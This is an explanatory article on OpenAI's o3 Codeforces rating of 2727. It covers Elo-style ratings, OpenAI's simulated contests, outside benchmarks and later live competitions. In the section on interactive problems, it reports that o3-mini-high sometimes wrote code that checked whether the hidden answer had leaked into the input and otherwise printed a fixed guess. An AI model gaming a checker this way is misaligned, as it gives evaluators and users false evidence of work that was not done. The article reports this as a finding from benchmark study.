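# OpenAI o3's Codeforces rating of 2727

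## What did OpenAI announce about o3 and Codeforces?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a new language model, o3, and reported that it had a rating of 2727 on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, with higher numbers reflecting better results against other competitors. OpenAI listed o3's predecessor, o1, at 1891. By a count that circulated at the time, fewer than two hundred active human competitors were rated above 2727. OpenAI estimated o3's rating from contests the company simulated and scored itself, not from official rated contests, and did not publish a description of its method that day.

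Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering, while an ordinary language model starts writing its answer at once. OpenAI trains them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to good results. When OpenAI introduced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it reported that scores rose with more of this training and with more test-time compute, the computing used while the model answers.

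Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, announced the 2727 rating early in a livestream of about twenty minutes, when he presented the coding results. According to the machine transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, Chen said that o3 reached the figure at OpenAI's "most aggressive" settings for test-time compute, so subscribers would not necessarily get the same performance in ordinary use. He did not say how long o3 had spent on each problem, how many attempts it had made or what they had cost.

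A chart later in the stream compared the whole family of models. The developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded ratings of 1258 for o1-preview, 1650 for o1-mini, 1891 for o1, and 2727 for o3. A smaller new model, o3-mini, was rated 1697, 1997 and 2073 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the new figures, because the company was only announcing o3 and o3-mini and opening applications for safety testers. It released o3 on 16 April 2025.

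### How contests and ratings work

Participants in a Codeforces contest have two or three hours to solve a set of algorithmic problems that range from easy to nearly impossible. For each problem, they write a program that must give the right output on a large set of hidden tests within time and memory limits. Each problem has a set starting value in points, which falls during the contest. The Codeforces user raoxj (2024) calculates in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that a correct solution in the last minute of a three-hour contest still earns about 52% of the full points. Each wrong submission before the correct one deducts another 50 points. Two people who solve the same problems can therefore finish far apart in the standings.

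Stronger competitors, usually those rated 1900 or more, enter Division 1 contests, and everyone else enters Division 2, which has easier problems. Some rounds combine the two divisions. Problems have ratings on the same scale as competitors, and a competitor has about an even chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. Problem ratings range from 800 for the easiest to 3500 for the hardest.

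Codeforces assigns titles by rating. Expert starts at 1600, candidate master at 1900, master at 2100 and international master at 2300. Grandmaster starts at 2400, international grandmaster at 2600 and legendary grandmaster at 3000. On the December chart, o1's rating was in the expert range, nine points below candidate master, and o3's was in the international grandmaster range.

The number itself has a precise meaning. Codeforces's founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, defined it through the probability that one participant finishes above another in the final standings, and described the system as very close to Elo, the chess rating. For competitors A and B with ratings R_A and R_B:

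$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The probability that one competitor finishes ahead of another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A competitor rated 200 points higher finishes ahead about three times in four, and one rated 400 points higher does so about ten times in eleven. After a contest, the site uses these probabilities to calculate each participant's expected place. Participants who finish higher than expected gain rating points, and those who finish lower lose them.

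For o3 at 2727 against o1 at 1891, the exponent is (1891 − 2727)/400 = −2.09. Ten to that power is about 0.008, so o3 finishes higher with probability 1/1.008, or about 99.2%. For o3 against a human rated 3800, the exponent is (3800 − 2727)/400 = 2.68. Ten to that power is about 481, so o3 finishes higher with probability 1/482, or about 0.2%, which is roughly one contest out of 480.

### How high 2727 was

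On a Codeforces leaderboard from early 2025, soon after the announcement, tourist led with a rating of 3856, jiangly had 3747, and the tenth-placed competitor had 3431. Ratings change with every contest, so the values on the day of the livestream would have been slightly different. Tourist was about 1,130 points above o3, a larger gap than the 836 points between o1 and o3.

A rating of 2727 was very high, though not the highest. The December 2024 newsletter post *o3, Oh My* quotes a social-media comment by Deedy that equated o3's rating with that of the 175th best human competitor. Deedy added that the median gold medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for secondary-school students, had a rating of 2469, and called o3's result "absolutely superhuman". By rating, that description is wrong if 174 humans were still ahead. At OpenAI, Chen recalled a best rating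 of about 2500 on a comparable site, which would mean losing to o3 nearly four times in five, and remarked that o3 had also passed the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One colleague still had a rating above 3000.

In its February 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI ranked o3 at the 99.8th percentile and among the top 200 active participants worldwide. These figures are consistent if Codeforces has around 100,000 active competitors. OpenAI acknowledged that the best humans remained much stronger, with solve rates above 85% in the contests it used. In the conclusion, OpenAI described its models as nearly matching the best humans in the world, which is generous given o3's odds of one in several hundred against the leaders.

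### Several ratings for the same models

Anyone who tried to follow the numbers across OpenAI's publications ran into a puzzle, since the rating of o1 kept changing.

| Source and date | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, introduction of o1, September 2024 | 808 | 1258 | 1673 | – |
| Willison, livestream chart, December 2024 | – | 1258 | 1891 | 2727 |
| o3-mini system card, January 2025 | 900 | 1250 | 1841 | – |
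| *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, February 2025 | 808 | 1258 | 1673 | 2724 |
| Release of o3, April 2025 | – | – | – | 2706 |

In September 2024, GPT-4o, the ordinary language model OpenAI used as a baseline, was at the 11th percentile. o1-preview, the early version of o1 available to the public from that month, reached the 62nd percentile, and the full o1 reached the 89th with a rating of 1673. By December, o1's rating was 1891. The 218-point gain implies that the December version would beat the September version about 78% of the time. In February 2025, the paper again gave o1's rating as 1673.

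None of these publications explains the two figures. One commenter on Codeforces thought that 1891 belonged to o1-ioi, a version with extra training for the informatics olympiad, but another pointed out that OpenAI had listed that model at 1807. Others suggested o1 pro mode, a setting that uses more compute on each answer and comes with the most expensive subscription. None of these guesses has been confirmed. Extra compute may not explain the difference, because OpenAI had written in September that it tested o1 at the maximal test-time setting unless it specified otherwise.

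It seems at least as likely that o1 itself had changed. OpenAI had not yet released the full model in September, but it had by the December livestream. The smaller models' ratings support this explanation. o1-preview has 1258 and o1-mini has 1650 in both months, though in September users in a thread by sberens were still working out which rating belonged to which model. If OpenAI had changed its test in between, those numbers should have changed too, unless it merely copied them over. Willison, in *o3-mini-system-card.pdf*, took the third set of values from OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the safety document published in January. OpenAI noted there that its comparison values for live models came from their latest versions, and that exact results can vary with system updates and prompts. That would explain some drift, though the note is not specifically about Codeforces. In the same month,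 OpenAI (2025) wrote in its release post *OpenAI o3-mini* that o3-mini at medium effort matched o1 on Codeforces. Medium effort had scored 1997 in December, so OpenAI must have been comparing it with the stronger version of o1.

The three figures for o3 are much less of a problem. The 2724 belongs to an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, and the 2706 belongs to the released model. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) claimed a new best result on Codeforces but gave the numbers only in a chart. The newsletter 42neurons reported them that day as 2706 for o3 and 2719 for o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI repeated both numbers in a later chart, which noted that the models had used tools. The released o3's rating is practically the same as the 2727 announced in December, since a gap of 21 points makes the December model only a 53% favourite over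 the April one.

### The first reaction

Within hours, the user Qingyu posted the chart on Codeforces with the remark "I've checked today is not April 1st". Commenters responded with jokes, gloom and disbelief. One wrote that they would believe the rating only after o3 was tested in a live contest, and that comment soon had a score of +55.

Much of the disbelief came from people who had been paying for o1. One gave it a 1400-rated problem, and it failed twenty times. Another found that it could barely solve most problems rated 1500 to 1600, and a subscriber to o1 pro mode put the limit at 1600 to 1700, with some 1800s. Because o1 had performed well below its 1891 rating for them, they saw little reason to trust the 2727 rating for o3.

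These complaints are weak evidence. People remember and post the failures, and even a human rated 1891 should miss a 1400-rated problem about one time in eighteen. In the September simulations, OpenAI had also allowed its models ten submissions per problem with feedback from the real tests, which a chat window does not offer. Still, the complaints point to an unevenness that a single rating doesn't show. One commenter observed that o1 could solve a 2400-rated problem and then fail on a 1200-rated one, a pattern few humans share.

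Several people in the thread also mistakenly believed that running o3 had cost thousands of dollars per contest problem. That figure came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles featured in the same livestream. For Codeforces, OpenAI had shown only a scatter plot of rating against estimated cost.

The most careful response came from raoxj, who asked what a model would have to solve to perform at 2727. For each of the eight latest Division 1 and combined contests, raoxj looked up the score of the human whose performance came closest to that level. raoxj then assumed that the model solves problems in order of difficulty, each within the first minute and on the first try. Such a model loses no points for time, so it needs fewer problems than a human with the same score. In the pure Division 1 rounds, it had to solve the problems rated 1600 to 1700 every time and those rated 2100 to 2400 perhaps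 60 to 80% of the time. Allowing for one wrong submission per problem raised the required success rates but did not change which problem was decisive. A model could therefore be rated 2727 without being able to solve 2700-rated problems. The reasoning about the scoring rules is sound, but the argument depends on the one-minute assumption, and OpenAI reported in February that it had credited o3 with typical human solving times for its main result.

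On 21 December another user, di_z (2024), in *Petition*, asked Codeforces to arrange a proper trial of o3. di_z complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew which problems the model had solved, or whether they were new. Under the proposal, an OpenAI engineer would paste the problem statements into the model during a live contest, submit its code, and then publish a screen recording. This would take little effort. Codeforces would create special accounts for AI systems and exclude them from the calculation of human ratings. di_z had in mind the precedent of AlphaGo, the Go program whose public matches in 2016 and 2017 had settled a similar argument. The post had a score of +94 after about three hours.

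A public match of that kind eventually took place on a different site with a later system. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 in Japan, an OpenAI agent solved all five problems in the algorithm division and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

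## How was the rating of 2727 calculated?

OpenAI has not published how it calculated the 2727 rating. The closest published explanation is an appendix to its February 2025 paper on competitive programming, which covers only the 2724 rating of an early o3 checkpoint. The two ratings are so close that OpenAI probably used much the same procedure for both, but it does not say so.

### From twelve contests to one number

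OpenAI tested o3 on 102 problems from 12 contests held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024. It calls them Division 1 contests, though only four were for Division 1 alone. The other eight combined the divisions and started with problems rated 800 or 900. All 12 took place after the cut-off of o3's training data, which is the main protection against contamination, where test problems or their solutions appear in that data. As a second check, OpenAI ran an embedding search, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The search should therefore find even reworded copies of contest problems. OpenAI reported that o3 had not seen the test problems in training.

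OpenAI left out one contest because it had an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges queries and answers with the judge while it runs, and this was inconvenient to grade. The omission can't matter much. If o3 had performed 300 points below its average in that contest, including it as a thirteenth would have lowered the average by about 23 points. Otherwise, OpenAI included every Division 1 problem from after the cut-off that it had access to, but it didn't explain what limited its access.

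o3 wrote 1,162 solutions for each problem, or roughly 118,500 in all. A learned scoring function ranked the solutions to each problem, and o3 could submit ten of them. OpenAI does not describe the scoring function further. A problem counted as solved if any submission passed the full set of tests.

OpenAI then had to estimate o3's score on each problem it solved, because a solution earns fewer points the later it is submitted. In the two-hour example in the Codeforces rules, a problem that starts at 1,000 points loses 4 points a minute. OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem in the same contest after the same number of failed attempts. For example, if o3 solved that 1,000-point problem on its first submission, and the median human who did so took 40 minutes, o3 would get 840 points.

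DeepMind had faced the same difficulty with its programming system AlphaCode, the source of OpenAI's ten-submission rule. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind simulated the time penalties for its main estimate and calculated the best and worst rankings that any times could have produced. OpenAI published a single rating for o3 without a range.

The total for a contest gave o3 a place among the humans who had really taken part. OpenAI then looked for the rating R that made all these places most likely. Each human with rating R_j either finished behind o3 or ahead of it, so for one contest the likelihood is

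$$L(R)=\prod_{j\ \text{behind}} p_j(R)\ \prod_{j\ \text{ahead}}\bigl(1-p_j(R)\bigr)$$

where p_j(R) is the probability that o3 beats that human under the site's usual formula. The product is largest at the rating where the expected number of wins equals the actual number.

The calculation finds the rating at which a model's expected number of wins against human contestants equals its actual number. For example, if a model beats humans rated 2600 and 2400 and loses to humans rated 3000 and 2800, it has two wins. A model rated 2600 would be expected to win 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.50 + 0.76 = 1.59 times against these four, which is too low. At 2800 the sum is 2.41, which is too high. At 2700 it is 0.15 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.85 = 2.00, so the model is rated 2700. OpenAI applied this method to all the contestants in all twelve contests and averaged so that contests with more participants did not count for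 more. It reported that the method recovered the known ratings of human competitors.

*Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) explains that Codeforces takes the geometric mean of a participant's expected and actual place, finds the rating that would predict that place, and moves the participant's rating halfway towards it. A real account therefore approaches its level over several contests. OpenAI's 2724 is instead an estimate of o3's strength, so an account that had entered these twelve rounds might have ended with a different rating.

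A Codeforces user who analyzed the same twelve contests with Carrot, a tool that estimates performance ratings, got an average of about 2836. The user did not explain why this was higher than 2727, but some difference in that direction is expected. A bad contest puts far more people ahead of a top competitor than a good contest puts behind them, so bad contests lower a single fitted rating more than they lower a plain average of twelve performances. OpenAI does not seem to have chosen the calculation that gives the highest rating.

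The rating might change if the test were repeated. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran five other models three times each on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 in the first run and 1483 in the third. DeepSeek v3.1's rating in one Division 1 contest differed by 1,348 points depending on whether it solved a single problem. The choice of contests mattered even more, as DeepSeek was rated 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4.

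These swings overstate the uncertainty for o3. Zheng and colleagues drew three solutions per problem, while OpenAI drew 1,162, and o3 got most of its problems right so often that it would surely solve them again. OpenAI also used only the harder contests. Scores still vary between contests of the same kind, though. DeepSeek scored 2242 in one Division 2 contest and 1898 in another. If o3's results varied by 250 points between contests, an average over twelve contests would have a standard error of about 70 points. On that assumption, o3 was still clearly far above o1.

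### What o3 solved, and what selection added

OpenAI published the result for every problem. By difficulty, with the problem ratings as OpenAI printed them, they come out like this:

| Problem rating | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1900 | 38 | 37 | 97% |
| 2000–2400 | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| 2500–2900 | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| 3000–3500 | 24 | 3 | 13% |
| All | 102 | 73 | 72% |

The three successes in the last row were on problems rated 3100, 3300 and 3400. Two of the failures were on problems rated exactly 3000, so the count for problems rated above 3000 is 3 of 22.

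o3 missed only three problems rated below 2500, and two of those ratings look wrong. They belong to the final problems of Pinely Round 3 and Hello 2024, listed at 1900 and 2000 although each comes after a problem rated 3500. A public copy of Codeforces's problem data has the Hello 2024 problem at 3500. (It is also interactive, so OpenAI did not exclude every contest with such a problem.) That leaves one real failure on easier material, problem B of Codeforces Round 934, rated 2000.

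In the same round, o3 solved problem D2, which is rated 2800. Of its 1,162 solutions to D2, 14 were correct. Ten picked at random would have included a correct one about 11% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first. For problem B, only one of the 1,162 solutions was correct, and it was not among the ten that o3 submitted.

OpenAI lists how many of the 1,162 solutions were right for each problem, so one can add up what different ways of choosing would have achieved across all twelve contests:

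| What goes to the grader | Problems solved, of 102 |
|---|---|
| One solution picked at random | 46 on average |
| Ten solutions picked at random | 62 on average |
| The top-ranked solution only | 62 |
| The ten top-ranked solutions | 73 |
| Every solution | 79 |

The ranking therefore helped about as much as nine extra tries would have. o3 solved every problem for which it had at least nine right solutions, and two for which it had only six. It missed only six problems for which it had any right solution. It had no right solution for the other 23 problems it missed, so no method of selection would have helped with those.

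OpenAI had tried to get the same benefit for o1-ioi, its olympiad version of o1, with a selection procedure designed by engineers. Without selection, o1-ioi was rated 1807. When OpenAI discarded the programs that failed the example tests printed with each problem, the rating rose to 2092. In the full procedure, the model also wrote test inputs, and OpenAI's software grouped programs that produced the same outputs and ranked the candidates. This raised the rating to 2214, a total gain of 407 points.

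With o3, the engineers left much of this work to the model. OpenAI observed that when an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that solved the problem by brute force, trying every possibility. Such a program is far too slow to submit but easy to get right, so o3 could run both programs on small inputs and check whether their outputs matched. Human competitors do the same and call it stress testing. The model learned to do this through reinforcement learning, without anyone programming it in, and OpenAI presents this as evidence that general training beats hand-built strategies.

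The ratings support that conclusion. o3 is 510 points above the full o1-ioi system, which is the fair comparison because both ratings include selection among many candidates. The larger gap between o3's 2724 and o1-ioi's 1807 without selection can't all be credited to better reasoning. OpenAI did not publish a rating for o3 without selection.

### Speed on the easy problems

raoxj's December argument was based on the points a model could gain through speed. In a fuller version of the post, raoxj estimated that the "reasoning skill" behind a rating of 2727 was about 2200 to 2300, the level of a master. raoxj also thought the jump from o1 to o3 was closer to 400 to 600 points in problem difficulty than to the roughly 800-point difference in their ratings.

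Speed has raised an AI system's Codeforces performance before. In late 2023 the Codeforces user Chilli found the accounts that DeepMind had used to test AlphaCode 2, AlphaCode's successor, and reconstructed its results. In Codeforces Round 880 the system performed at 2196, but humans who solved exactly the same problems had performances as low as 1640. AlphaCode 2 gained the difference of about 550 points mostly by being quick.

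But it does not explain o3's 2724, because o3 got the median human's score on each problem and so gained nothing by answering quickly. This rule puts o3 at a disadvantage on easy problems, since the median solver of an 800-rated problem is much slower than the top people o3 was competing with. OpenAI said that o3's actual thinking times would have produced a higher rating if it had enough hardware to run all its attempts at once. o3 also solved hard problems, including 8 of the 11 rated from 2700 to 2900. A human rated 2727 should solve about half of those or slightly fewer.

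Results from single rounds still fit raoxj's description. In Codeforces Round 969 (Div. 1), o3 solved only the problems rated 1700, 1800 and 2300. OpenAI has not said which timing rule it used for the December figure of 2727. If it had used real thinking times, the rating would probably have been well above 2724, although the models behind the two ratings may not have been identical.

### Where o3's conditions differed from a human's

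The median rule removes o3's speed advantage but not its ability to work on every problem at once. A human who spends an hour on one problem has an hour less for the others. o3 produced nearly 34,000 programs for the 29 problems it failed to solve without losing any time on the 73 it solved. One commenter on raoxj's post made a similar point, suggesting that an average yellow-ranked competitor, a level below grandmaster, would also perform at 2700 if given a week for a contest and credited with proportionately shorter times, though nobody has tested this. raoxj proposed allowing the model only a few minutes and stretching its submission times to the length of the contest.

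Parallel work also affects how well the problem ratings reflect difficulty for o3. As raoxj pointed out, a problem near the end of a combined round can get a higher rating than it would in a Division 1 round, because many people who could have solved it run out of time first. o3 works on the problems in parallel, so it never runs out of time in this way. Both parts of the final problem at Good Bye 2023 were rated 2700, and more than 1,000 of o3's 1,162 solutions to each part were right. On problem E in the same contest, which was rated only 2300, six were right. Some of the highly rated problems o3 solved may therefore have been rated that way partly because they came late in the contest. This probably raised o3's rating more than any other feature of the simulation, though nobody has measured by how much.

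Having ten submissions per problem gained o3 a few problems at most. During a round, humans learn only whether their program passes the pretests, a smaller set of tests. Codeforces runs the full tests after the round, and a program that fails them scores nothing, as the user djm03178 explains in a guide to the site. o3 learned the full result at once and could try again. But it solved 62 of its 73 problems on the first submission, and only one problem took it more than four. On the remaining 11, a human would also have had a second chance whenever the pretests caught the mistake, and OpenAI notes that Division 1 pretests usually do. Humans, however, can earn 100 points each time they find an input that breaks a rival's program, which o3 had no opportunity to do.

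When a model has several solutions to a problem and only some are right, its score depends on the order in which the evaluator submits them. Zheng and colleagues found this weakness in other simulations, where the best and worst orders differed by up to 394 points in a single contest. o3's rating is fairly safe from it because OpenAI submitted solutions in the order of their ranking and counted the failures, 24 across all twelve contests.

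OpenAI did not disclose the price or running time of generating 1,162 solutions per problem, which comes to almost 10,000 programs for an average contest. Codeforces has no rule for weighing that much computing against the resources of a human contestant. Subscribers who tried problems in a chat window did not have this much computing, and even o3 solved only 46 of these 102 problems on average with a single attempt at each and no ranking of solutions.

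## Did independent tests and live contests confirm the rating?

Outside evidence on o3's rating is indirect because OpenAI never released the early checkpoint behind its published Codeforces results. Outsiders could test only the o3 released in April 2025, or related models. One outside test rated a smaller related model about 600 points below OpenAI's own figure, probably in large part because the test allowed one attempt per problem and no tools. In live contests, later systems performed well above the level OpenAI had claimed for o3.

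### The o3 that OpenAI released

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested o3 before and after its release. In December 2024, a preview version solved 76% of the puzzles with limited computing power and 88% when ARC Prize lifted the limits. The released model did much worse, scoring 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At medium effort it returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, but solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%. At high effort it answered just 37 puzzles, too few for a fair score.

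OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that users would not get as much test-time compute as the preview had used. Part of the drop may have little to do with ability, because OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model directly on those puzzles. OpenAI's own Codeforces figures for December and April differ by only 21 points.

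The puzzle scores show how much the version and the computing budget can affect results, but not that o3 had become worse at programming contests. If an outsider had rated the released o3 at ordinary settings and got a lower number, that alone would not have proved the December figure wrong.

### Outside ratings of related models

Two weeks after the livestream, a team at Alibaba published *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that used a bot to submit each model's programs to Codeforces, so that the site's real tests and time limits applied. The benchmark included 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024 and allowed up to eight attempts per problem. It left out pure Division 1 contests because most models struggled with even the easiest problems there. OpenAI's o1-mini came first with a rating of 1578, followed by Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview at 1261.

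Quan and colleagues did not test o3, but their result for o1-mini is a useful check on OpenAI's numbers. Their rating differed from OpenAI's 1650 by 72 points, a small gap that makes the higher-rated competitor only a 60% favourite. For GPT-4o the gap was 140 points (668 against OpenAI's 808), though the two tests may have used different versions of the model. The procedures also differed, because Quan and colleagues assumed that a model submits every solution within the first minute. These results suggest that OpenAI's ratings for its weaker models are roughly right, but the test left out the hardest contests, so it provides little evidence about o3's 2727.

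In June 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger gap. It tested models on 584 problems from Codeforces, olympiads and university contests, collected as each contest unfolded and before solutions appeared online. Each model had a single attempt and no tools. The smaller o4-mini, at its high effort setting (o4-mini-high), had the highest rating, 2116, but OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini. In a contest, a competitor rated 2719 would finish 97% of the time ahead of one rated 2116.

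o4-mini-high solved 83.1% of the problems rated up to 2000, 53.5% of those rated from there to 3000, and none rated above 3000. No other model solved any of the hardest problems either. The published percentages for easy and medium problems are all multiples of 1/71, so the scores seem to rest on 71 problems per level and not on the full 584.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues also calculated ratings differently from OpenAI. They treated each problem as an opponent with its own rating, instead of placing the model among human contestants, so the usual Elo formula gives the chance that the model solves it. They then looked for the rating that best explained the model's successes and failures, starting from a prior, or initial guess. Apart from the effect of that prior, the expected number of successes must again equal the actual number, but here a success is a solved problem, not a win against a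 person. When two models attempt the same problems, their ratings therefore depend only on how many they solve, not which ones. Failing an easy problem because of a typing mistake lowers a model's rating as much as failing a hard one beyond its ability.

When o4-mini-high could not run its code, it produced an unusually large number of programs that did not compile. A separate study compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from humans of similar rating. o3-mini had 45 more programs than the humans that failed the examples printed in the problem statement. A human would normally run those examples before submitting, and so would a model with tools.

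### Why 2116 and 2719 can both be right

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the gap by testing o4-mini at medium effort. Its rating was 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten, a gain of 541 points. They conjectured that tools accounted for most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to OpenAI's figure of 2719. With a terminal, a model can compile its program, run the problem's printed examples, stress-test its answers and look for patterns in small cases.

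The conjecture is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it by giving the model tools and rerunning the benchmark. Reasoning effort is another possible explanation. With one attempt, the high setting scored 323 points more than the medium one. Each pass at the high setting cost about $200, so they stopped at three attempts. If OpenAI's figure came from the high setting, effort could explain a good part of the remaining gap. They also warned that some laboratories add 200 to 300 points to their ratings by assuming instant typing. This may apply to o4-mini, but not to o3's 2724, which OpenAI based on median human solving times.

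OpenAI's published results for o3 allow a more direct comparison because they show how many of the 102 problems it would have solved with different numbers of submissions. The method from LiveCodeBench Pro converts those counts into approximate ratings. The estimates below ignore the prior and assume that problem ratings are spread evenly within each difficulty band from the previous section.

| Solutions submitted per problem | Problems o3 solves, of 102 | Approximate rating |
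|---|---|---|
| One, picked at random | 46 | 2100 |
| Ten, picked at random | 62 | 2500 |
| Ten, ranked highest | 73 | 2800 |

With a single attempt, o3's rating is about 2100, almost the same as o4-mini-high's. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o3 could write and run code while it worked on a problem, so a lack of tools does not explain the low figure. For o3, the extra attempts and the ranking seem to account for most of the gap to 2700. This may not be true of o4-mini, a different model that faced different problems. Still, the comparison makes it hard to read LiveCodeBench Pro as a refutation of OpenAI, because the 2116 rating reflects what a user gets from one answer, while the 2719 rating is for a system that can try again.

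The result on the hardest problems is harder to dismiss. o4-mini solved none of the problems rated above 3000, even with ten attempts, whereas o3 solved 3 of 22 by choosing the best ten of 1,162 solutions. If LiveCodeBench Pro's hard level also had 71 problems, a system with o3's success rate would have solved nine or ten of them.

A rating from 2024 contests also might not have lasted. In LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini-high performed above 2300 in some earlier contests but around 1900 in the most recent ones. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suspected that problem setters had begun to choose tasks that defeat language models, to discourage cheating. o4-mini-high also did worse in contests that combine the divisions (1840) than in Division 2 (2174). Most of the contests OpenAI used for o3 were also combined rounds, though they took place before September 2024.

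Newer models score far higher. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), a team at NVIDIA ran LiveCodeBench Pro and found that the model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. The team did not report results for the hardest problems separately.

### The informatics olympiad of 2024

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), with the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. The model scored 213 of 600 points, close to the middle of the field. Picking the 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average, so its selection procedure added almost 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just over the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

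OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, which scored 395.64 within the normal limit of 50 submissions. For each problem, o3 produced 1,024 solutions and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to produce. This version of o3 was newer than the one in the Codeforces test and had more recent training data. OpenAI reported that the olympiad took place after this version's training cut-off and that a search found none of the olympiad's problems in the training set.

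This result comes from a different contest with a different scoring system, but OpenAI again ran the test itself, after the event. The result is also consistent with a fairly wide range of ratings. The median gold medallist was reportedly rated 2469 on Codeforces, and o3 finished only about 36 points above the gold threshold, which a strong grandmaster rated below 2727 could also do.

### Later systems in live contests

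In 2025 OpenAI's systems began to place near the top of contests run by other organisations. Only five of 330 human contestants finished ahead of its entry at that year's IOI. The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams of three share one computer for five hours, followed in September. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and that an official judge evaluated its submissions in parallel with the teams'. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the contest archive CPHOF. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

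OpenAI's entry combined several general reasoning models. GPT-5 solved eleven of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. No newer ICPC final is available for comparison. Dubai had planned to host the 2026 finals in November, but ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

In 2025, OpenAI came second in the heuristic division of the yearly final held by AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. It led for most of the ten hours but lost to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. Contestants in this division compete for the best score on one open-ended problem that is too hard to solve perfectly. The final also has an algorithm division, where programs must give exact answers, as on Codeforces.

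A year later OpenAI won both divisions. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem that they expected to favour humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. In the algorithm final, OpenAI's agent earned all 8,300 points. None of the 12 human finalists solved problem C or E, and the best of them earned 4,300 points.

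OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder ran it, and the agent had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, told viewers that the agent was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it that scales up computing. According to The Decoder, he also estimated that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

An NVIDIA system achieved a similar result at the IOI in August 2026. Ficek and colleagues ran it on the problems during the contest, before the organisers made them public, and it scored 535.4 of 600. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure that People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also gives. The system kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. But the run was unofficial, the olympiad did not supervise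 it, and the system used up to 760 graphics processors at once.

The system worked on each problem in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to write the next batch. In the last round it wrote 1,000. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version scored 304 points with single attempts and 502 after five rounds. Five repeats of the 2026 run with a simpler version averaged 521.72, so the win was not luck, although the weakest repeat, at 495.0, fell just short of Xu.

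In these contests, systems built on reasoning models beat the best humans on new problems and against the clock. That answers an objection many people raised in December 2024, that such results would never hold up outside a company's own simulation. But the contests took place nine to twenty months after o3's announcement and used newer models, so they are not evidence about o3 itself. Minaiev's remark suggests that even half a year made a large difference at the top. OpenAI's systems went from the middle of the IOI field in 2024 to first place at AtCoder in 2026, so they must have passed the level of a human rated 2727 at some point, but the contests don't show whether they did so with o3.

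### Interactive problems

Interactive problems, in which a program can ask the judge only a limited number of questions, remained difficult for language models after o3. For example, the judge might hide a row of eight zeros and ones, and the program must find the third zero by asking for the sums of stretches of the row. If the first four numbers add up to 2, they contain two zeros, so the third zero is in the second half. The program can then search that half in the same way.

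Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell to around 1500 on such problems. o3-mini-high sometimes wrote code to bypass these problems instead of solving them. For one problem from a 2025 regional championship, its program checked whether the hidden answer had been left in the input, as happens in a special testing mode, and otherwise printed a fixed guess.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, tested 16 model configurations on 322 interactive problems from Codeforces, AtCoder, the IOI and the ICPC. The models had to write a complete program without trying it out first. The two best, both from late 2025, got these results:

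| Model | All problems, one attempt | All problems, five attempts | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.4% | 75.2% | 36.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.2% | 70.5% | 34.0% | 49.2% |

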